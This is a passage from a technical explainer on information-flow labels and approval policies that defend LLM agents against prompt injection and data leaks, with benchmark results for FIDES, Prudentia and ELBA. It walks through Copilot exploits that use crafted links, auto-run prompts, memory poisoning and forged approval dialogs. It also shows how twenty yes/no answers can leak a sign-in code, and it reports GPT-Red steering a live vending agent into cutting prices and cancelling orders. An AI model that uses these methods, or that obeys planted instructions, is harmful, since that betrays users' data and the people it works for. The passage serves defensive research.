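The premise that Dana wrote her own message can fail, even though it sounds the safest of the four and Costa and colleagues assume it in their threat model. In two attacks on the personal version of Microsoft Copilot, the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website, and text in the link became a prompt in the victim's logged-in session. SearchLeak began the same way in Copilot's business search.

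Varonis' *Reprompt* describes the first attack, which became public in January 2026. Copilot treated the text in the link as if the user had typed it, and requested pages from the attacker's server with the user's data in the URL. The server's replies contained further instructions, so the attacker could choose each question after seeing the previous answer. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data from such URLs only on the first request. In a test, it removed a secret phrase from the first request but let it through in the second. The leak continued even if the user closed the tab. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News.

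Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes a link that also removed the need for confirmation. Normally, the text in a link only filled in Copilot's message box, and the user still had to press Enter. An undocumented setting in this link made Copilot run the text as soon as the page loaded. Copilot then sent data from the victim's connected accounts out through its own web request, as described earlier. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

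Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, about eight months before the fix. Microsoft listed it as CVE-2026-24301 with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

To see how the two rules would handle such a link, suppose it reaches an agent that tracks labels. The agent searches the mailbox and keeps the results in a variable, as FIDES does, so the mail has no influence on the next decision. It then requests a page from the attacker's server with the variable's content in the URL. The mail's reader set doesn't include the attacker. The outcome depends on how the software labels the text from the link:

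| Label on the link's text | Trusted-action rule | Reader check | Either is enough | Reader check required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusted, as the user's message | passes | fails | allowed | blocked |
| untrusted | fails | fails | blocked | blocked |

If the software labels the text as the user's, the combined rule releases the mail to the attacker. This can happen because the mail is kept in a variable. If the model had read the mail directly, the context would have become untrusted, and the request would have failed both rules.

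The combined rule would still have limited Reprompt. The reply from the attacker's server is untrusted, so once the model had read it, the next request would fail both rules. The attacker would get the data requested in the link but could not ask for more. CoSnitch needed no follow-up requests, because a single URL could hold the results of several searches.

The software should therefore label text in the message box as trusted if Dana typed it and untrusted if it came from a link. Varonis likewise advises vendors to treat links and pre-filled prompts as untrusted, and to keep safeguards active through repeated and follow-up requests. Requiring Dana to press Enter gives her a chance to read pre-filled text, but pressing it is weak evidence that she did.

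Stored memories also need to keep the labels of their sources. CoSnitch included a method for a web page to write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page. If an agent later loads such a memory as trusted text, without the page's untrusted label, it treats the attacker's instructions as the user's in every conversation.

### Releasing only a yes or no

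Dana may be willing to tell a contractor whether the budget covers his fee without telling him the total. FIDES can produce such an answer with its isolated model. The agent specifies the answer's type, and the software enforces it through constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit a given format. If the type is yes-or-no, the model can return only yes or no, even if the data contains planted instructions.

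Costa and colleagues add this type to the label and order types by how much information they can hold:

yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

The answer for the contractor has the reader set {Dana, Li, Priya} and the type yes-or-no. A policy could let the agent send him yes-or-no answers drawn from the budget but still block free text. In the paper's own example, which concerns integrity, a policy lets an untrusted source influence an important action through a single yes-or-no answer, because that answer carries at most one bit.

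The limit applies to each answer separately, so a series of answers can reveal much more. A rule that permits yes-or-no answers would allow 20 of them, which is enough to identify Dana's six-digit sign-in code, just as 20 calls to the two availability tools were. The first question could be whether the code is below 500,000, and each later question would halve the remaining range.

The labels can't detect this. Joining a label with itself changes nothing, so 20 yes-or-no answers together still have the type of one. The software has to keep a separate total. If release i has nᵢ possible values, the total must satisfy

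log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ ≤ B,

where B is the number of bits that Dana is willing to release. With B = 10, at least one answer pattern leaves 977 or more possible codes. The total has to cover every session and every recipient, because an attacker could ask ten questions today and ten tomorrow, or use a second account.

Even a correct total of the bits released doesn't measure harm. Whether Omar is about to lose his job is a single bit, but Dana's company may want to protect it more carefully than the whole budget.

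APPA similarly limits what a temporary copy of the conversation can return. It accepts yes-or-no values, numbers within a fixed range and choices from a fixed list, but rejects free text. A number between 0 and 999,999 would fit this format and reveal the sign-in code at once. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore don't treat the format check as declassification. They require a separate rule before the returned value can have more readers than its source. They also note that a manipulated model can return a false value in the correct format.

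In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value for release, but only trusted code can release it. The code converts the value to a standard form, checks it, and permits its use in one named destination field. The paper calls this declassification, although it makes untrusted data usable, since the value comes from text that an attacker may have written. The same design could let Dana tell Karl about her free afternoon. Code could reduce her calendar to a time interval and release only that interval to him.

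The paper's list of suitable forms would need changes for private data. It includes hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Anyone who receives a plain hash of a six-digit code can compute the hashes of all one million possible codes and find the one that matches.

### Approving a call, a source or a label

If no rule covers a release, the agent has to ask someone. Dana could give three kinds of approval, with very different effects:

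| What Dana approves | What changes | What the agent may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One call, such as sending a particular summary to Omar | no label | send that summary to Omar once |
| Data as trustworthy, such as a mail with a list of tasks | the mail's integrity label becomes trusted | act on the mail without further questions |
| A lower confidentiality label, such as adding Omar to the budget's readers | the budget's reader set grows | send Omar anything based only on the budget |

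The narrowest way to release data is to approve a single call. In APPA, an approval covers only the exact call submitted, leaves every label unchanged and doesn't permit later calls. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to the agent that requested it, the sink, the text, the versions of the sources and the policy in force. If the agent rewrites the summary after Dana approves it, the agent has to ask again. But once Omar receives the summary, the system can't control what he does with it.

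Endorsement means approving data as trustworthy, and it saves time when many actions depend on the same source. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted decision. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

Endorsement can also release private data. Garby and colleagues describe declassification, which weakens confidentiality, as the mirror image of endorsement, which weakens integrity. Their proof that endorsement leaves confidentiality intact doesn't apply to a policy that allows any call passing either the trusted-action rule or the reader check. Suppose Dana endorses a stranger's mail without noticing the planted instructions in it. The context still counts as trusted after the model reads the mail. If the instructions then make the agent send the budget to the stranger, the policy allows the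 call because it passes the trusted-action rule, even though it fails the reader check. A safer policy would require the reader check for every outbound call that endorsed data may have influenced.

Lowering a confidentiality label has the widest effect because it applies to every later use of the data. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask for the other two kinds of approval, but they deliberately left this one out. They argue that whether private data should be released often depends on the situation, and that approving individual calls accounts for this better than changing the label. Dana may want Omar to know the budget's total before Thursday's meeting, but not the salaries in the same file. Changing a label makes more sense when the label is out of date, for instance after the company has published the figures.

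### How Prudentia reduces the number of approvals

Prudentia is built on FIDES and differs mainly in giving the model the label of its context and the policy for each tool, so the model can plan around a block instead of discovering it when a call fails. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the content and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the content, or read it without endorsement and accept the restrictions.

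Kolluri and colleagues measure human effort in two ways. Let n be the number of tasks and v(τᵢ) the number of tool calls in the run τᵢ that fail their policy and therefore need a person's approval. Then

- the HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks;
- TCR@k (for "task completion rate") is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with v(τᵢ) ≤ k.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, fails one and completes the others with 0, 2 and 5 interventions. Its HITL load is 7. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@2 is 50%, and the rate with unlimited interventions is 75%.

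These measures correct an unfair comparison in earlier tests, which counted the tasks a label-tracking agent completed without any approvals and compared that number with the count for an unprotected agent that could do anything. In products, agents without label checks often ask for approval before each consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues made their basic agent do the same.

They tested the agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks, and averaged the results over five runs. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

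| Agent | HITL load | Tasks completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, which asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia's load in the table comes from its reported 2.9-fold reduction from the basic agent. With this model, Prudentia needed only slightly fewer interventions than FIDES, but the share of tasks it completed without any intervention was 9 percentage points higher.

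Prudentia's largest reduction relative to FIDES came with another model, o4-mini, where the load fell from 36.8 to 19.2, a factor of 1.9. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks in that test, 73.2% compared with 75.7%, and failing more tasks can lower the load because it counts only completed ones. Dividing each load by the completion rate still leaves a reduction by a factor of about 1.85, so the extra failures probably explain little of the gain.

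On WASP, a benchmark of tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no interventions, while the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every call needed for a normal task and stop every call that came from an attack. The tests therefore measure how often an agent would have to ask for approval, but not whether people would answer correctly. Prudentia hides only untrusted data in variables, so the tests are better evidence about integrity than about shrinking reader sets.

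### What an approval prompt must show

People who see too many approval requests start accepting them without reading, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. A reader check reduces the number of requests by, for example, letting Dana's agent write to Li without asking. The remaining requests are those where someone would receive data they don't have permission to read, so a careless answer matters more.

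Attackers can also target the approval request. The Hacker News describes Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack that forged approval dialogs in Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for programmers to get users to approve malicious code. In Prudentia, the label check decides when a call needs approval, so planted instructions can't suppress the request. They could still mislead Dana if the model wrote the explanation she reads. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the request to future work, but suggest showing the labels and where the data came from, since attackers can't alter the labels.

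For the summary that Dana wants to send to Omar, the software should build the prompt from its own records and include:

- the exact text, with any attachments, quoted messages and hidden characters;
- Omar's account and everyone else in the audience, including the operators of servers that a link would contact;
- the reason for the block, which is that the summary draws on the budget and Omar may not read it;
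- any untrusted source that influenced the decision to send the summary, such as a stranger's mail;
- the scope of the approval, which is this message only.

Dana works with Omar every day, so she would probably approve a prompt that mentions only an email to him. The prompt needs to name the budget so that she can choose between approving its release and asking for a summary of the mail alone, which Omar is already allowed to read.

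Dana may also be the wrong person to ask if Priya decides who can see the budget. In that case, the software should send the request to Priya. APPA can require several people to approve the same call, or accept a decision from a fixed rule or a second model, just as FlowSeal uses a separate model to judge a message. A model can handle repeated requests without fatigue, but it can be wrong, so APPA requires the developer to specify in advance what each approver may allow. Dana's company could let a model approve replies about meeting times and send every request involving the budget to Priya.

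## Label checks in test results and in products

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks also used for Prudentia's approval counts. They ran 97 user tasks and 36 attacks, pairing each task with every attack in the same environment. Their main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they averaged the results over five runs.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

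The attacker in these tests knows which tools the agent has and plants instructions in data that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They derived the list of people allowed to read an email from its sender and recipients. For integrity, they labelled as untrusted every type of data that the benchmark's attacks use to carry instructions. If one attack used the body of an email, for example, they labelled all email bodies untrusted.

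Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, which reads every tool result directly. Hiding untrusted results in variables, as FIDES does, reduced the number to 21. Those 21 succeeded because the agent could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With policies, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

These counts follow a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 20 successes against the basic agent with policies, although its figures for the four environments add up to 18. Costa and colleagues dismissed all of them for one of three reasons:

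- AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy blocked.
- The policy allowed the action on purpose, as with a Slack message that told a channel's members only what they could already read.
- The planted text changed only the wording of the agent's answer, for instance by making it recommend a place.

The review seems fair, but the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Every field that an attack used was labeled untrusted, and the software stops any call that breaks a policy, so the zero confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't measure how often a real product would mislabel a stranger's text as trusted.

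The policies also stopped the agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight each environment equally.

| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
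| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Average with GPT-4o | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| Average with o1 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

On average, the policies halved the basic agent's completion rate. FIDES's rate fell much less because its context stays trusted for longer. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model, while o1, a model trained to reason before answering, made fewer of these mistakes. Other failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the trusted-action rule blocks a payment once the agent has read that file.

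Both models date from 2024, so these completion rates and attack counts may not hold for current agents.

### What the tests show about confidentiality

None of the published runs used the reader check alone. Of the 27 tools with a policy, 21 had only the trusted-action rule, including the tools for sharing a file and posting to a web page. Five accepted a call that passed either the trusted-action rule or the reader check, and one required both.

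The reader check must still have stopped some of the attacks. Once the basic agent has read planted instructions, its context is untrusted, and every later call fails the trusted-action rule. Five tools allow a call that passes either rule, so for them the decision then depends on the reader check. But the version of the reader check that was tested also rejected messages with untrusted links. Costa and colleagues don't report how many messages failed because of their readers and how many because of a link.

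The travel tasks give a little evidence of how label checks affect task completion. Many of them use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no data reaches an unauthorised reader, and none did. The basic agent completed 73% of these tasks with policies and 70% without, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The reader check evidently has little effect on completion when everyone involved may read the data. These tasks don't show its effect when a summary draws on several files with different readers, which is where label creep would appear.

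Later tests by Kolluri and colleagues again allowed an outgoing message if it satisfied either rule. To measure how well the reader check works, researchers would have to run it alone on documents with different permitted readers. They would then count the private facts that reached someone outside the reader set and the permitted messages that the check blocked.

AgentDojo also leaves out most of the routes through which data leaked in the documented exploits. It simulates the applications, but not a browser that displays the agent's answers or a chat server that requests a page to build a preview, so it can't detect a leak through a rendered image, a link preview or a relay. This is why the attacks that changed only the wording of an answer counted as harmless. In a real chat window, an attacker who can add a sentence to an answer may also be able to add an image, which was enough to leak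 data in EchoLeak.

The list of FIDES policies also lacks an entry for opening a web page, though it has entries for downloading a file and posting to a page. If tools without an entry ran unchecked, the tested agent could have sent private text in a URL, as ShadowLeak did, without breaking any policy.

A benchmark could cover these routes by displaying each answer in a real browser, posting each message in a real chat service, and recording every request that reaches a test server. PromptArmor's public website records preview requests this way, but its visitors test agents without label checks.

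### Microsoft's Agent Framework

The version of FIDES that Microsoft released in May 2026 replaces reader sets with the three confidentiality levels mentioned earlier:

public < private < user identity.

Code that runs before and after every tool call keeps a context label, which is the highest level of anything the model has read so far. A developer can give each tool a ceiling, in a setting called max_allowed_confidentiality. If c is the context's level and m the tool's ceiling, the call may go ahead only if

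c ≤ m.

A separate setting blocks a tool from running in an untrusted context. Unlike the rule for mail in the FIDES tests, the ceiling applies even in a trusted context. If Dana herself asks the agent to post a private file through a tool with a public ceiling, the framework stops the call.

According to Microsoft's documentation, what happens next depends on the configuration. By default, the tool doesn't run and the model receives an error. The developer can instead have the software ask the user, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block, and can override it. In a third mode, the software tracks labels but blocks nothing, so the developer can estimate the number of false alarms before turning on enforcement. Private data can still leak in this mode.

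The ceiling belongs to the tool, so it can't vary with the recipient. Suppose Dana's summary counts as private and her agent has one tool for sending mail:

| Recipient of the summary | Reader check | Ceiling set to public | Ceiling set to private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Omar | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| An outsider | blocked | blocked | allowed |

No ceiling gives the right answer for both Li and Omar, because c and m are the same in both calls. The developer could write a separate mail tool for each group of recipients, but Dana's two documents already have different groups, and each new document could add another. The highest level, "user identity", has the same weakness because it covers both Dana's personal data and Omar's, so a tool that may send one may also send the other.

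The framework treats a file without a label as public, so a confidentiality ceiling doesn't protect it. According to Microsoft's release post, unlabelled tool output counts as trusted, which contradicts the documentation. The post lists other limits of this experimental release, including that one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted and that approval requests give the user little detail. It includes no test results.

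The framework checks tool calls, so an image in the agent's answer doesn't go through the ceiling test. The documentation tells developers to sanitise the model's output separately. In a related post, Microsoft suggests treating a rendered link as a public channel unless its host is on an allowed list. That would stop private data from reaching an unknown server, but it wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where the browser contacted an allowed Microsoft host that acted as a relay.

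Microsoft has published a prototype that comes closer to full reader sets, with labels that can list individual readers. It is a gateway program that sits between an agent and its tools. Its chat policy looks up a channel's members before each post. For every tool, a developer has to describe the format of the results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. GitHub's command-line coding agent also has an experimental option that tracks labels, but it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools.

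The same post proposes a method that takes less work for tools that nobody has labelled. MCP lets a tool's maker state whether the tool only reads data and whether it contacts the outside world. A read-only tool can always run if it doesn't contact the outside world. If it does, it can run only when all its arguments are public. The second rule would have blocked ShadowLeak's request, because the URL contained text from a private mailbox. The method depends on the maker having described the tool correctly.

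### Labels in a programming language

Agent Framework adds label checks to an ordinary Python application, and the developer has to make sure that nothing bypasses them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) relies on the programming language for this instead. Its system, ELBA, has the model write its actions as programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. A program whose type is "integer", for example, can do arithmetic but can't open a file or contact a server.

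Each action goes through these steps:

1. The application asks the model for a program of a particular type.
2. The software checks the program's type. If the type is wrong, the program doesn't run, and the model receives the error and tries again.
3. If the type is right, the program runs. It can read more data and ask a model for another program, which has to pass the same test.

ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for confidentiality and integrity. LIO keeps a current label that becomes stricter as the program reads data, like the context label in FIDES. Before each write, LIO compares this label with the sink's label. If Dana's agent writes a program that reads the budget and then posts to a public page, the program passes the type check but stops with an error at the post. The type check ensures that every action goes through LIO, so a program that tries to contact a server through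 an ordinary network function has the wrong type and never starts.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for correctly typed programs also holds when a model writes parts of the program. The guarantee covers the surrounding application if the developer also writes it in Haskell. The developer could then treat the display of an answer as a labelled sink, a step Agent Framework leaves to separate code. But type checking doesn't detect a reader the developer left out. If the developer lists only a Slack channel's members as its audience and omits the preview service, a link can still carry data to an attacker.

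ELBA's isolated models can also call tools, unlike those in FIDES. Each can keep doing so until its own label forbids the next call. Its result goes back to the main program sealed, so the main program's label doesn't change.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four newer models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT 5.4 from OpenAI. They paired 21 user tasks with 5 attacks, for 105 pairs. Every model resisted the attack in all 105 pairs, in three formats, even with the policies switched off. These attacks succeeded 152 times against GPT-4o in the earlier tests, but they can no longer be used to tell a protected agent from an unprotected one, at least on these tasks.

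To find out what would happen if a model did give in, the researchers forced it. When one of ELBA's subordinate models received data with planted instructions, they removed the real task from its input and left only the attacker's text. They ran all 105 pairs seven times, for 735 forced attacks per model:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no policies (of 21) | Ordinary tasks completed, policies (of 21) | Forced attacks that succeeded, no policies (of 735) | Forced attacks that succeeded, policies (of 735) |
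|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 310 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 275 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 114 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 195 | 0 |

Up to 42% of the forced attacks succeeded without policies. The zeros in the last column were reached after a review of 29 runs in which AgentDojo had counted a visit to a fixed, harmless URL as a successful attack.

This test is more informative than the ordinary one because it shows what the policies stop once the model has failed. But it doesn't isolate the reader check, since ELBA's policies cover both confidentiality and integrity. For instance, whenever a model reads untrusted data, it loses any privilege that the data's source doesn't have.

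The policies also block a web request if the agent has already read sensitive data, even when the URL contains none, because the choice of URL could reveal something about that data. A rule like this would stop ZombieAgent, which FIDES can miss when the attacker's URLs are in variables.

Enforcing policies still greatly reduces the number of ordinary tasks completed with these models. Across all four, ELBA completed 64 of 84 tasks without policies and 37 with them. The total for CaMeL, which writes its whole plan before it reads any data, fell from 61 to 20. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

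### Whether better training makes the checks unnecessary

If current models resist every attack in the benchmark, a developer could reasonably ask why they should use label checks that stop an agent from completing so many tasks. The best evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models with prompt injections. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time, and the model scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect injections in developer tools and web browsing.

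An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0005, the chance of at least one success is about 5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 2,000. A real attacker might do worse by repeating similar messages, or better by learning from each failure. OpenAI measured the 0.05% rate against the same attacker that helped train the model, although in situations that were not used in training.

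GPT-Red's results against earlier models show how much these rates depend on the attacker. In scenarios that OpenAI reproduced from an earlier contest, human testers found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. The human results alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also worked against a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red made the real agent cut prices and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, but others could train a similar attacker.

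A reader check doesn't become weaker when the attacker improves, if the labels and the audience are correct. Whether this protection is worth the tasks the agent can no longer complete depends on the data and on the alternative. For an agent that handles only restaurant bookings, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate may well be low enough to go without label checks. For an agent with access to salary files, the usual alternative is to ask a person before every consequential action, and Prudentia needed far fewer such requests than an agent without labels.

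Training against prompt injection also fails to prevent many leaks that don't involve injection. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's sixfold improvement as a reason to leave injections out of their study, but their three attacks succeeded without them. FlowSeal's checks limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items across all their tests. Training against injection also wouldn't prevent the leak of early sales figures in Microsoft's example, because nobody attacks the agent there.
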